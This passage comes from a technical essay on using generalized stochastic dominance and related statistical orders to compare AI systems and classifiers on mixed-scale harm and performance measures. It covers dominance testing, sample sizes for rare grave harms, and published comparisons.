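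People who give grades absolute priority will agree with every GSD ranking under the standard R₂. They compare expected scores for the grades and use average loss only to break ties. A GSD-dominating system has at least as good an expected score on every admissible scoring and at least as low an average loss, so they will never prefer the dominated system. However, GSD cannot use this priority to rank more pairs. If system A has a better expected score than B on every admissible scoring but costs thousands more per use, GSD leaves them incomparable, while these people choose A.

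### Choosing R₂

All these objections concern the statements in R₂, which the evaluator supplies. *Multi-Target Decision Making under Conditions of Severe Uncertainty* (2022) states that the analyst defines a suitable preference system beforehand. Jansen's list of the group's publications includes one on procedures for eliciting such preferences and another on preference systems that vary with the state of the world.

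*Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* uses an R₂ that compares only distances on the cardinal dimensions. If two outcomes have the same cardinal values but different grades, R₂ treats the improvement in grade as equivalent to no change, so the two outcomes must have equal utility. But R₁ requires the outcome with the better grade to have strictly higher utility. As printed, the preference system is therefore inconsistent whenever the set of outcomes contains such a pair.

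Weakening R₂ cannot reverse a strict ranking, but it can turn a tie into a strict ranking. An evaluator who gets a tie from GSD should therefore check whether the two risk profiles are alike or match only in their averages and grades, as those of S and T do.

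## When the order gives no verdict

Under GSD, one dimension on which the other system does better is enough to leave a pair unranked. Suppose an evaluator compares two systems on d dimensions, and on each dimension either system is equally likely to lead, independently of the rest. Each system then has a chance of 2⁻ᵈ of leading on all of them, so the chance that one of the two does is

2 × 2⁻ᵈ = 2¹⁻ᵈ.

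If the dimensions are independent, the chance that one of two systems leads on all of them is a half for two dimensions, about 6 per cent for five and about 0.2 per cent for ten. Ten systems make 45 pairs, so with five dimensions only about three pairs would have a leader on everything. Real dimensions are rarely independent. One system will lead on every dimension more often than this if some systems are better built than others, and less often if developers reduce one harm at the expense of another.

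A single ordinal dimension can also block a verdict. System A dominated system B on the four grades of harm. Suppose that A's chance of grave harm rises from .0100 to .0101, while its chance of serious harm falls by the same amount. A no longer dominates B, and no saving of money can restore the ranking. With m, s and g again for the harm scores of the three grades, B's average harm minus A's is now

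0.01m + 0.01s − 0.0001(g − s).

B is therefore better only for someone who thinks that the step from serious to grave harm is more than 100 times as bad as a minor and a serious harm together. If A caused just one more grave harm than B per million uses, it would still not dominate B, but someone who preferred B would then need a factor of 10,000.

Whether such an objector is unreasonable depends on the grades. In the MIT survey of AI risks, the smallest catastrophic financial loss is 1,000 times the smallest severe one, so the top grade could easily imply a factor of 100.

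### The GSD-front

An evaluator with many unranked pairs can still discard every system that another one strictly dominates. The remaining systems form the GSD-front. *Statistical Multicriteria Benchmarking via the GSD-Front* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2024) introduced it for comparing classifiers, programs that sort items into categories, and contrasted it with the more familiar Pareto front. A classifier is removed from the Pareto front only if a single competitor beats it on every data set, which means doing at least as well on all measures and better on at least one.

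Their example has three classifiers and four data sets. Each entry gives a classifier's accuracy and how fast it trains.

| Classifier | Data set 1 | Data set 2 | Data set 3 | Data set 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | .70, slow | .80, medium | .90, fast | .95, slow |
| K2 | .75, slow | .85, fast | .91, fast | .96, slow |
| K3 | .99, slow | .91, fast | .85, fast | .75, slow |

K2 beats K1 on every data set. K2 and K3 each beat the other on at least one data set, so both are on the Pareto front. K3's four results are the same as K2's in reverse order, except that K3 has .99 where K2 has .96. If the data sets are equally likely, pairing K3's result on set 1 with K2's on set 4, and so on, gives a coupling in which K3 is never worse. K3 therefore dominates K2, and only K3 is on the GSD-front. First-order dominance would give the same result, since the argument uses only the order of the accuracies.

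The Pareto front misses this because it ignores how outcomes are distributed and compares results only within each data set. The GSD-front is never larger than the Pareto front, since a classifier that wins on every data set also has a higher expected utility under every admissible function. In practice it can be much smaller. Jansen and colleagues observe in their slides for the paper that the Pareto front commonly contains every classifier when measures conflict within a data set and data sets conflict with each other. The GSD-front's extra verdicts depend on treating equal results on different data sets as interchangeable. If the four data sets stood for four groups of patients, replacing K2 with K3 would leave one group better off and another worse off, and only the Pareto front would reflect that.

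A place on the GSD-front means that no other system in the comparison makes this one redundant. It doesn't mean that the system is the best, or even that it could be. Jansen and colleagues describe the members as those that can potentially be optimal in expectation, which is slightly too generous. Consider a new system D beside A and C, with A as it was at first:

| System | At least minor | At least serious | Grave |
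|---|---|---|---|
| A | .10 | .03 | .01 |
| C | .07 | .05 | .02 |
| D | .09 | .04 | .015 |

Neither A nor C dominates D, so D is on the front. But an equal mixture of A and C has chances .085, .04 and .015, and its average harm, which is the midpoint of A's and C's averages, is 0.005m lower than D's. So at least one of A and C has a lower average harm than D, whatever the scores. An evaluator who compares each system with mixtures of the others can therefore drop D without assuming anything more about the harms.

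A system off the front may also be better than some systems on it. B is off the front because A dominates it, but B's average harm is much lower than C's when the scores rise steeply. A buyer who can't get A may have good reason to prefer B to C.

### Forgiving small violations

To get more verdicts, an evaluator has to assume more. The proposal that seems mildest is to ignore sufficiently small violations of dominance. Almost stochastic dominance, from the finance literature, measures violations by area. If each system's chance of losing more than t is plotted against t, the area between the two curves favors the first system where its curve is lower and the second system where its curve is higher. Kamihigashi and Stachurski's version of the measure divides the area that favors the first system by the total area, so it equals 1 when that system dominates.

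Suppose system X loses nothing in 99 uses out of 100 and $1,000 in the other, while system Y loses $100 every time.

- For t between $0 and $100, Y always loses more than t and X does so in 1 per cent of uses. The area in X's favor is 0.99 × 100 = 99.
- For t between $100 and $1,000, only X can lose more than t. The area against X is 0.01 × 900 = 9.

The measure is 99/108, or about .92, and the ratio of the areas is 11 to 1. Each further dollar of loss adds some harm. If the worst dollar is at most k times as bad as the mildest, X has the lower expected harm whenever 99 is greater than 9k, so only someone who finds some dollars of loss more than 11 times as bad as others could prefer Y. Almost dominance thus assumes a limit on how much the harm from equal-sized losses can differ. It also needs a cardinal scale, because stretching the scale changes the areas.

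Kamihigashi and Stachurski recommend a different measure that needs only an order. It is the largest share of pairs, across all couplings, in which the first system does at least as well as the second. This equals 1 minus the share that Koperberg's formula gives. They derive the measure from two axioms: it should be at least as large as any share of the two profiles that can be split off and put in the right order, and it should never exceed the largest such share. No other measure satisfies both. The measure also extends to several harms at once, where it becomes a problem of optimal transport, the mathematics of finding the best way to move one distribution onto another.

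In the example, X scores .99 because it does worse than Y only when it loses $1,000. If that loss were $1 million, X would lose $10,000 per use on average, a hundred times as much as Y, and would still score .99, while the area measure would fall to .01. On the grades, C scores .98 against A, and A scores .97 against C, so the higher score favors C even though its extra failures are the serious and grave ones. Under this score, a failure counts as negligible if it is rare enough, however bad it is, which is a poor assumption for harms.

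A tolerance also breaks transitivity. Suppose each system in a series has a chance of grave harm one percentage point higher than the last and is otherwise harmless. With a tolerance of 1 per cent, each system counts as nearly dominating the one before it, but the eleventh does not nearly dominate the first, because its chance of grave harm is ten percentage points higher. An evaluator who chains such verdicts together can arrive at a much worse system.

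### Putting the worst outcomes first

Risk managers in information technology, by contrast, often care most about extreme events, because an organisation can usually absorb small losses. Rass, König and Schauer (2022), in *Decisions with Uncertain Consequences*, propose an order for them based on moments. The k-th moment of a loss is the average of its k-th power, and as k grows, it depends almost entirely on the largest possible losses. One risk profile ranks ahead of another if its moments are no larger from some k onwards. Rass and colleagues prove that extreme losses, beyond some threshold, are then no more likely under the preferred option.

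With grades, the rule simplifies to comparing the chances of the worst grade, then moving to the next-worst grade only if those chances tie. The order is therefore complete, and it ranks the four systems A, B, D, C from best to worst. A and B tie for the lowest chance of grave harm, and A has a lower chance of serious harm than B.

The altered A, whose chance of grave harm is .0101, ranks below B. The extra 1 in 10,000, which earlier only blocked dominance, now reverses the ranking. If the grades are numbered 1 to 4, the altered A has lower moments than B up to the 16th and higher ones from the 17th on, and the order disregards the first 16. The rule adds absolute priority for avoiding the gravest outcome. The H-dominance of Gravel and colleagues arrives at the same priority as grades become finer. Few evaluators would accept any number of serious harms to prevent one grave harm in a million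 uses.

The order does not always need this assumption to rank two options. In one of the data sets that Rass and colleagues use, experts assess two security installations. Three of six experts rated the first high risk, seven of nine rated the second high risk, and the rest chose medium. Tail-first comparison and first-order dominance both favor the first installation.

The order is complete for losses with finitely many grades, but not for all continuous losses. The original theory claimed completeness for every bounded loss with a continuous density. *Remarks on the tail order on moment sequences* (Bürgin, Epperlein and Wirth, 2021) refuted this by constructing pairs of smooth densities whose moments overtake each other infinitely often, so the order cannot rank them. The corrected theory admits only densities made of finitely many polynomial pieces. The paper also shows that games with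 payoffs ranked in this way may have no equilibrium, even with finitely many grades.

The order also does not solve the problem of mixed scales. Rass and colleagues call it meaningless to compare ordinal data with numeric data. An evaluator who measures some harms in grades and others in dollars would still have to decide which to compare first.

### Background uncertainty

Tarsney offers an ingenious way to get more verdicts from first-order dominance without restricting anyone's attitude to risk. His argument has five premises.

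1. It is irrational to choose an option that another option strictly first-order dominates. Even most rivals of expected utility theory accept this.
2. What matters is the total outcome. This is the sum of the option's own payoff and a background payoff, which covers everything else the agent cares about.
3. The agent is uncertain about the background payoff, and it is independent of the choice and of the option's own payoff.
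4. The background distribution has large tails, meaning that over any fixed distance its density changes by no more than some fixed factor.
5. The background distribution is wide in comparison with the stakes of the choice.

So an option with a higher expected payoff will often dominate once the background is included. Tarsney illustrates this by comparing doing nothing with a gamble that has equal chances of saving two lives and costing one. Without the background, neither option dominates. For any total x, the gamble lifts the total to x or more if it succeeds and the background was less than 2 below x. It pulls the total below x if it fails and the background was less than 1 above x. The first range of background values is twice as wide as the second, so if the background density never changes by more than a factor of 2 over a distance of 3, the gamble raises the chance of reaching x,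 whatever x is.

Tarsney's general theorem uses the same ratio of areas as almost dominance. An option dominates if the area in its favor, divided by the area against it, exceeds the largest factor by which the background density changes over the range of payoffs. Almost dominance limits how sharply an evaluator's utility can bend, while Tarsney's theorem limits how sharply the background density can fall and puts no limit on how sharply utility can bend.

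Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018) prove in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* that, for any two gambles with finite means, the first has the higher mean if and only if adding some independent noise to both makes it strictly dominate the second. The noise need not be enormous. In one of their examples, a gamble wins $12 or loses $10 with equal chances, and a background risk with a standard deviation of $3,525 makes accepting it dominate refusing. That noise is 99 per cent normal, but the remainder must have thick tails. Purely normal noise would fail because its density falls by ever larger factors further out.

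When an option offers a small chance of a huge payoff, dominance can require a much higher probability of success than a positive expectation does. Tarsney considers background uncertainty with a 95 per cent interval of 1,000 lives and an option that loses one life with probability ½ and saves two with probability p. The option has a positive expectation if p is above .25, and it dominates doing nothing if p is above about .2523. If success saves 2,000 lives instead, the expectation is positive if p is above .00025, but the option dominates only if p is above about .0030, which is twelve times as high. Tarsney counts this as an advantage, because it leaves people free to decline long shots.

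The second and fifth premises are easiest to accept for someone who cares about the total value in the world. Tarsney thinks such a person's uncertainty spans at least the value of a billion lives, because we know so little about the number and welfare of sentient beings in the universe. To show why distant galaxies could affect a choice made here, he imagines Methuselah, the only sentient being, who can have 100 happy years for certain or a 10 per cent chance of 1,500. Either choice seems reasonable. But if a box will then add or subtract a random number of years, typically thousands, the gamble gives him a better chance of reaching any given total, and it is hard to see what reason he could have to refuse it.

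A buyer of AI systems has narrower concerns. GSD ranked a system that costs $1,000,000 in 1 use out of 10,000 above one that costs $101 every time. A background with exponential tails would need an average deviation of about $50 million for first-order dominance to give the same ranking. A government might face that much uncertainty about its finances, but a user with $50,000 in savings does not. If the background loss has a fixed maximum, dominance is impossible however wide the background is, because only the risky system could push the total loss more than $101 above that maximum. Tarsney holds that even people with narrow concerns should not completely rule out any total, but he grants that this is controversial.

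For an institution that meets the premises, the argument supports GSD's neutrality towards risk in money, but it adds no verdicts there because GSD already compares averages. The argument can't be applied to the grades, where GSD most needs help, because a minor harm can't be added to a serious one. The nearest ordinal substitute for addition is to record the worse of the system's grade and an independent background grade. The recorded grade stays below a threshold only if both grades do, so the background multiplies A's and C's chances of staying below it by the same factor. Unless that factor is zero, the system that was ahead at a threshold stays ahead, and A and C remain incomparable however uncertain the background is.

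Tarsney points out that additive values can be derived, rather than given at the start, from a complete ranking of combinations of payoffs and backgrounds, if the ranking satisfies certain conditions. One condition is that any change in the payoff can be offset by some change in the background. But an evaluator who can say how much money offsets each change of grade already has the exchange rate that GSD was designed not to need.

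### Weights and votes

Fixed weights supply that rate directly, and with a number for every grade, they make any two systems comparable by expected value. Jansen and colleagues object that the choice of system then depends heavily on the weights and is dubious unless they are perfectly justified, especially when some measures are ordinal, like the EU AI Act's risk levels.

The evaluator can often settle a comparison without a precise value for any grade. When A cost its user 16 per use and B cost 15 on average, A was better exactly if m + s was worth more than 100 units of money. It is enough to agree that avoiding one serious harm is worth at least 100 units. This statement can be added to R₂, and evaluators can accept it even if they disagree about everything else.

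Another approach, used in *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026), is to rank one model above another if it does better on more of the measures. This can produce cycles. On formal logic questions in HELM MMLU, a benchmark of 23 language models on 57 subjects, ranking by accuracy, speed and length of output puts GPT-4 ahead of Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 ahead of GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 ahead of GPT-4. *Beyond Arrow* searched over sets of three measures and found cycles in 51 of the subjects. Averaging each model's ranks avoids cycles, but in 44 subjects adding one more model reversed the order of two others.

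Arrow's theorem, a 1950 result about voting, implies that no rule for three or more options avoids all such defects for every possible set of rankings. Gordienko and colleagues ask which sets of rankings are safe. With an odd number of measures, majority voting gives a consistent ranking if the models can be placed on a line so that each measure ranks one model highest and, on each side of it, ranks models lower the further away they are. The same holds if every group of models can be split into two parts so that each measure ranks one part entirely above the other, even if measures differ on which part is higher. A third safe case is near-consensus, when any two measures disagree about at most one pair of models.

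These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and majority voting often gives a consistent ranking without them. Across nearly 200,000 combinations of subject, models and measures, the majority ranking was consistent in 94 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for random rankings. But most of the measures were variants of accuracy. The majority ranking was always consistent with three measures of accuracy, and in 81 per cent of cases with one of accuracy and two of efficiency. On OpenML, a second collection, voting gave a complete ranking for 40 of 80 data sets, and one model beat all the others on another 21. For 18 of the remaining 19, Gordienko and colleagues produced a shortlist, the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it.

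However, consistency is not a reason to accept the result, because voting gives each measure equal weight and ignores the size of the differences. A system that is slightly cheaper and slightly faster would win by two votes to one against a system that does far less grave harm. Splitting the record of harm into three measures would reverse the result, so whoever chooses the measures also chooses the weights.

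### When someone must choose

The argument for leaving some pairs unranked is that the evidence doesn't determine their order. A published ranking of A over C would look like a finding about the two systems, but it would partly be a judgement about how bad minor harms are. Tarsney goes further, defending the view that any option is rationally permissible unless another option first-order stochastically dominates it. On that view, a buyer could rationally choose either A or C.

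But a buyer has to install something, and a regulator who postpones a decision leaves the existing system in place. Treating every unranked pair as a free choice can also leave a buyer with a worse system after a series of choices. The improved version of A, with one more harmless use in 100, strictly dominated the original A but was incomparable with C. A buyer could replace the improved A with C, and later replace C with the original A, without going against the order, and would end up with a strictly worse system than at the start. A buyer who chooses a single admissible scoring and keeps to it can't end up worse off in this way.

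This is a good argument for adopting a further assumption, but not for building one into the ranking. The assumption should come from whoever has the authority to make it, such as the regulator or the people who will bear the harm, and the incomplete order shows how little they need to decide. To choose between A and C, they only have to say whether one serious and one grave harm are together worse than five minor ones. They don't have to score four grades or weigh them against money. Most people could answer that question, and anyone who disagrees with the answer can see exactly which judgment they dispute.

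## Testing for dominance with a finite sample

An evaluator observes only a sample of a system's uses and must estimate its risk profile from the share of uses with each outcome. The evaluator can then check whether one system dominates another in the sample. But chance can produce a ranking in the sample that doesn't hold for the systems themselves, or hide one that does. Jansen and colleagues therefore developed a method for computing GSD from data and a statistical test for it.

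### The smallest difference in expected utility

X dominates Y if no admissible utility function gives X the lower expected utility, so it is enough to check the function that is least favorable to X. Define

d(X, Y) = the smallest value of E u(X) − E u(Y)

over all compatible utility functions that give the worst outcome 0 and the best outcome 1. X dominates Y exactly when d(X, Y) is at least zero.

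A linear programme finds this value in a sample. It has one variable, vᵢ, for the utility of each outcome vector that occurred, and two more for the best and worst possible outcomes. It minimises

the sum over all outcomes of vᵢ × (share of X's uses with outcome i − share of Y's uses with outcome i)

subject to these constraints:

- The worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 1.
- vᵢ ≥ vⱼ whenever R₁ ranks outcome i at least as high as outcome j.
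- vₖ − vₗ ≥ vᵣ − vₜ whenever R₂ ranks having k instead of l as at least as large an improvement as having r instead of t.

Suppose an evaluator samples 100 uses each of systems A, B and C, and the four grades of harm happen to occur exactly as often as their probabilities imply. With no information in R₂, the programme gives these results:

| Comparison | d | The least favorable utility function counts only |
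|---|---|---|
| d(A, B) | 0 | grave harm |
| d(B, A) | −.02 | whether there was any harm |
| d(A, C) | −.03 | whether there was any harm |
| d(C, A) | −.02 | serious or grave harm |

A dominates B in the sample, while A and C are incomparable because d is negative in both directions.

The constraints from R₂ make the programme computationally demanding. With s different outcomes, R₁ can contain up to s(s − 1) ordered pairs, and R₂ can compare each pair with every other. In the worst case, Jansen and colleagues count s⁴ − 2s³ + s² comparisons, which is of order s⁴. This is about 1.6 billion comparisons for 200 different outcomes, and about 10,000 times as many for 2,000. Sorting the observations by grade lets their code skip many of these comparisons.

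d is easier to compute when the set of outcomes is rich enough to guarantee that the utility functions are additive. With one amount of money and any number of grades, d is then the smaller of two numbers. The first is the difference in average amounts, divided by the distance between the best and worst possible amounts. The second is the smallest difference between X's and Y's chances of landing in an upper set of grades, excluding the empty set and the full set. An evaluator can compute both without comparing pairs of pairs. Jansen and colleagues expected a drastic reduction in computation of this kind for a single cardinal dimension.

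### Choosing the null hypothesis

A statistical test rejects a null hypothesis only when the data would be unlikely if that hypothesis were true. At the usual 5 per cent level, the test rejects a true null hypothesis at most 5 per cent of the time. Someone who wants to show that X dominates Y would therefore like to reject the null hypothesis that X does not dominate Y.

This hypothesis is too broad to test. Suppose A dominates B, and both cause grave harm in 1 use out of 100. If A's rate of grave harm were higher by one in a trillion, A would no longer dominate B, but no feasible sample could distinguish the two versions of A. A valid test declares dominance for the altered A at most 5 per cent of the time, so it can hardly declare it more often for the original. A larger sample wouldn't help, because there is always a smaller alteration that it can't detect. *Statistical Comparisons of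 Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* concludes that, at least for first-order dominance, a consistent test of this hypothesis seems unattainable. Such a test would become certain to detect true dominance as the sample grew.

Jansen and colleagues instead take "Y dominates X" as the null hypothesis. This null hypothesis has a natural worst case, in which X and Y have identical profiles, and an evaluator can simulate that case from the data. But rejecting it supports a weaker conclusion, only that Y does not dominate X. X may dominate Y, or the two may be incomparable.

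### Shuffling the results

If the two profiles were identical, it wouldn't matter which results came from X and which from Y. A permutation test uses this fact:

1. Compute d(X, Y) for the actual samples.
2. Pool all the results, and split the pool into two groups of the original sizes.
3. Compute d for these groups as if they were the samples of X and Y.
4. Repeat this for every possible split.
5. Reject "Y dominates X" at the 5 per cent level if the actual value is higher than at least 95 per cent of the shuffled ones.

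Two samples of 100 can be split in about 9 × 10⁵⁸ ways, so the evaluator draws a large number of splits at random. Each split changes only the shares in the objective, so the evaluator needs to compute the constraints only once.

The shuffled values show what happens when the profiles are identical, but the null hypothesis also covers cases in which Y is strictly better. The test is valid only if those cases don't lead to more false rejections than identical profiles do. Statisticians suggested permutation tests for ordinary stochastic dominance in 1958 and 1989 without formally justifying them. *Testing Conditional Stochastic Dominance at Target Points* (2025) supplies a justification for continuously distributed data, but grades are not continuous, so it doesn't cover them. For GSD, Jansen and colleagues simply state that identical profiles are the most conservative case.

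Evaluators often give two systems the same tasks, so the results come in pairs. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* describes its test as randomly swapping the two classifiers' results on each data set, but the steps it lists shuffle the pooled results of both classifiers. Swapping within pairs is better for shared tasks because it keeps differences in task difficulty from obscuring differences between the systems.

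Comparing many systems requires a stricter significance level for each test. Ten systems give 90 ordered pairs, and the simplest correction divides 5 per cent by 90, which is 1 in 1,800. A thousand shuffles are too few to estimate a probability that small.

### Reversing the roles

To see whether X and Y might be incomparable, Jansen and colleagues run the test again with X and Y swapped. The null hypothesis is then that X dominates Y, and the test rejects it if d(Y, X) is unusually high. They treat a failure to reject as a lack of evidence for incomparability.

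A failure to reject doesn't establish that X dominates Y, especially in a small sample. The reversed test is also poor at detecting incomparability, because d(Y, X) is high only when Y comes close to dominating X. In very large samples of A and C, d(A, C) would be close to −.03 and d(C, A) close to −.02, while the shuffled values would be close to zero, so neither test would reject even though neither system dominates the other.

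In their later paper on the GSD-front, Jansen and colleagues use a version of the test that can detect incomparability. It rejects "Y dominates X" if d(Y, X) is unusually low, meaning some admissible utility function clearly favors X. Such tests cannot establish dominance, even in combination, but with enough data they reject both "A dominates C" and "C dominates A". These two rejections establish incomparability at the 5 per cent level, because if either system did dominate, the test of that claim would reject it at most 5 per cent of the time.

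### Regularisation

The original test has trouble detecting even a clear lead. When X dominates Y in the sample, d(X, Y) is usually zero, however far ahead X is. For example, A does better than B at two of the three thresholds, but d(A, B) is zero because they tie on grave harm. If more than 5 per cent of the shuffled samples also reach zero, the test can't reject the null hypothesis.

Jansen and colleagues respond by dropping utility functions that barely separate outcomes of different rank. They require every strict improvement, and every strict difference between improvements, to have a size of at least δ. A linear programme finds the largest δ that the observed outcomes allow. The test then requires a fraction ε of that value, where ε is between 0 and 1.

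With four grades, the largest possible minimum is a third. As ε goes from 0 to 0.5 to 1, d(A, B) rises from 0 to .005 to .01, so the statistic now reflects the size of A's lead. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* reports simulations with a minimum of 0.00001 and seven classifiers whose true order was known. The regularised test recovered that order at least as well as the unregularised one in all twelve scenarios.

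Larger values of ε amount to strong assumptions about harm. On the four-grade scale, ε = 1 leaves only evenly spaced grades, so the test compares averages, which an ordinal scale doesn't support. At ε = 0.5, no step between neighbouring grades can be more than four times as large as another. The scores 0, 1, 10 and 100 are ruled out once ε exceeds 0.03. A failed to dominate B when A's chance of grave harm was .0101 instead of .0100, but it does dominate once ε exceeds about 0.01.

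A rejection remains valid after regularisation. If Y dominates X under all the original utility functions, it also does so under the remaining ones, so rejecting the regularised hypothesis counts against the original one too. The danger is in reading the result as evidence that X dominates Y. A high value of d now means only that X does not do much worse than Y under any of the remaining functions, and the functions that give the most weight to grave harm are among the first that regularisation removes.

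### Unrepresentative samples

The permutation test assumes that the observations are independent draws from the profiles of interest. Surveys often violate this assumption because some people are easier to reach than others. Jansen and colleagues raise the same concern about collections of test problems for machine learning, because the criteria for selecting the problems are often unclear.

To check how much this matters, they use a contamination model. It assumes that a share γ of each sample may be wrong in any way at all, while the rest is sound. The worst case for X replaces that share of X's results with the worst possible outcome and the same share of Y's results with the best. Since these outcomes have utilities 0 and 1, the statistic falls from d to

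(1 − γ)d − γ.

The robust test compares this value with the most favorable version of each shuffled value, (1 − γ)d′ + γ, where d′ is the value before contamination. A shuffle therefore counts towards rejection only if

d − d′ > 2γ/(1 − γ).

With 1 per cent contamination, the actual value must exceed the shuffled one by more than .02, and with 5 per cent by more than .105. The rule is cautious because it compares the lowest value that contamination allows for the actual samples with the highest it allows for each shuffle.

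### Men and women in a German survey

Jansen and colleagues applied the test to a subsample of 100 men and 100 women from the 2014 edition of their German survey data, in which income is cardinal and health and education are ordinal. They wanted to know whether women were poorer than men under every compatible way of valuing the three dimensions together. The null hypothesis was therefore that women dominate men, and they tested it with 1,000 shuffles.

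The test rejected this hypothesis at about the 5 per cent level when ε was 0.5, 0.75 or 1, but not when it was 0 or 0.25. So the evidence that women do not dominate men depended on removing many of the utility functions that GSD allows. In two further examples, on credit applicants and skin disease, rejection required an ε of at least 0.75.

The reversed tests all had p-values above .95, where a p-value is the share of shuffles that count against rejection. Jansen and colleagues report this as no evidence of incomparability, but incomparable groups could produce such values too. The main test is more informative. For the larger values of ε, d(men, women) was higher than in about 95 per cent of the shuffles. It would have been low if any remaining utility function had strongly contradicted dominance.

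Very little contamination overturns the result. Even with full regularisation, the test rejects only up to a γ of about 0.0075, which is less than one person in each group of 100. (The paper's text gives 0.075, but its chart ends at 0.0125 and the text also describes a drastic change beyond 0.01.) The actual value of d was therefore only about 0.015 above the level needed for rejection, on a scale where the best and worst outcomes are 1 apart.

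Other results are more robust. In their later paper, Jansen and colleagues found that four rival classifiers did not dominate a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier. This finding holds even if about 7 of the 80 data sets are contaminated, which corresponds to a margin of about .19 by the same formula. Garces Arias and colleagues also use tests of this family to compare human-written and machine-written text.

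### Rare grave harms

Dominance often turns on the rarest outcomes, about which a sample contains the least information. Suppose that a system causes no grave harm in n independent trials. If its true rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that the data don't rule out at the 95 per cent confidence level:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

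because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A hundred trials without grave harm leave an upper bound of about 3 per cent, and a thousand leave 0.3 per cent. To bring the bound down to one in a million, an evaluator needs about 3 million trials without a single grave harm.

If neither sample contains a grave harm, the linear programme treats the two systems as equal on grave harm, whatever their true rates. Even when grave harms are fairly common, small samples often fail to rank the systems correctly. C causes grave harm in 2 uses out of 100 and A in 1, but in samples of 100 uses each, there is about a 39 per cent chance that C causes no more grave harms than A.

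Averages on a cardinal dimension have the same weakness. One of the earlier systems lost $1,000,000 in 1 use out of 10,000 and nothing otherwise. A sample of 1,000 uses has a 90 per cent chance of containing no such loss, in which case the system appears to cost nothing. It would then seem to dominate a system with the same grades that costs $50 per use, although its own true average cost is $100. Shuffling can't correct this, because it only rearranges the losses in the sample.

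The remaining uncertainty matters more when the worst outcome is more harmful. After 1,000 uses without a catastrophe, the upper bound on its probability is still 0.3 per cent per use. If a catastrophe is 1,000 times as harmful as a severe loss, as it can be on the MIT survey's scale, catastrophes could add as much as three times the harm of a severe loss to the average harm per use.

An evaluator who wants evidence of dominance on the grades can test each threshold separately and claim dominance only if X does significantly better at all of them. This keeps the rate of false claims below 5 per cent, but the test can establish dominance only if X is strictly better at every threshold, including the last. Even if X causes no grave harm in testing, Y must cause at least five cases in an equal number of uses for the difference to be significant at the 5 per cent level. If the two systems were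 equally likely to cause grave harm, all five cases would come from Y with probability 1/32, or about 3 per cent. With only four cases, the probability would be 1/16, or about 6 per cent. If Y causes grave harm once in 10,000 uses, observing five cases takes about 50,000 uses of Y on average.

Distinguishing two systems that both cause grave harm can take far more data. An evaluator needs about 1,800 uses of each system for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that C causes grave harm more often than A. For the same chance of detecting the difference between rates of .0101 and .0100, which was enough to stop A from dominating B, they need about 12 million uses of each.

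These numbers depend on the trials being independent and representative of the stated use. If a system causes grave harm only when someone deliberately attacks it, a million ordinary uses provide almost no evidence about how often it will cause that harm once attackers find it.

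## Published comparisons of AI systems

Jansen and colleagues, a group of statisticians, have used generalized stochastic dominance (GSD) to compare classifiers and ways of generating text. Separately, researchers at IBM have used first- and second-order dominance to compare language models. Most of the systems in these studies are now old, so the results are of historical interest but don't show how current models compare.

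The four GSD comparisons had these designs:

| Systems | Sample | Cardinal measures | Ordinal measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 classifiers (2023) | 16 data sets | Accuracy, area under the curve, Brier score | None |
| 7 classifiers (2024) | 80 data sets | Accuracy | Training time, prediction time |
| 6 classifiers (2024) | 62 data sets | Accuracy | Accuracy with damaged inputs, accuracy with damaged labels |
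| Human text and 5 machine methods (2025) | 50 prompts | Automatic quality score | Ratings by two people |

None of the four comparisons measured harms, but three used both ordinal and cardinal scales, as a comparison of harms would have to. Those three show how GSD behaves on real mixed-scale data.

### Eight classifiers on cardinal measures

*Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* compared eight classifiers, four built from decision trees and four regression models, on 16 standard data sets with two categories each. The three measures were accuracy, the area under the curve (the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one) and the Brier score (the average squared error of its predicted probabilities).

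The study treated all three measures as cardinal, so it did not mix scales. GSD then does little more than compare averages, one measure at a time. Gradient boosting, which builds a series of small decision trees that correct each other's errors, dominated the other seven classifiers in the sample. Its averages, calculated from the printed results, are .853 for accuracy and .886 for area under the curve. Random forests, which combine the votes of many trees, came next with .848 and .880.

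When the study treated the same measures as ordinal, only two of the 28 pairs could be ranked. Gradient boosting and a simpler boosted method each dominated a single decision tree. Every other ranking in the cardinal analysis depended on the assumption that equal differences in a measure matter equally anywhere on its scale.

The permutation test, which shuffles results between two classifiers, gave weaker evidence. Without regularisation, it rejected the null hypothesis at the 5 per cent level for only one of the 56 ordered pairs, and that result did not survive a correction for the number of tests. With a minimum utility difference of 0.00001, 11 pairs counted as significant for the comparison as a whole. Seven of these compared another classifier with the single tree, and the other four compared gradient boosting with weaker classifiers.

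Whether all 11 tests are significant depends on the correction for multiple testing. Dividing 5 per cent by 56 gives a threshold of 1 in 1,120. Seven of the 11 tests miss it, because between one and three of the 1,000 shuffles gave a result at least as strong as the actual data. In the other four, no shuffle did, but 1,000 shuffles are too few to establish a probability below 1 in 1,120. A looser correction, which limits the expected share of rejections that are false instead of the chance of any false rejection, would keep all 11.

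The study also describes these rejections as cases of significant dominance, which is more than the test can support.

### Accuracy and speed

In their 2024 study of the GSD-front, Jansen and colleagues compared seven classifiers on mixed scales, using results on 80 data sets from OpenML, a platform where users upload their own results. They kept accuracy cardinal. Because running times, unlike accuracy, depend on the computer, they sorted the times into ten categories and used only the order.

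The original averages, before the sorting into categories, make the outcome easy to follow. Lower times are better.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Training time | Prediction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | .854 | 7.019 | .458 |
| Decision tree | .831 | .199 | .055 |
| Gradient boosting | .820 | 9.561 | .407 |
| Support vector machine | .811 | 1.866 | .106 |
| Nearest neighbours | .789 | .012 | .291 |
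| Elastic net | .763 | 1.491 | .184 |
| Logistic regression | .761 | .370 | .062 |

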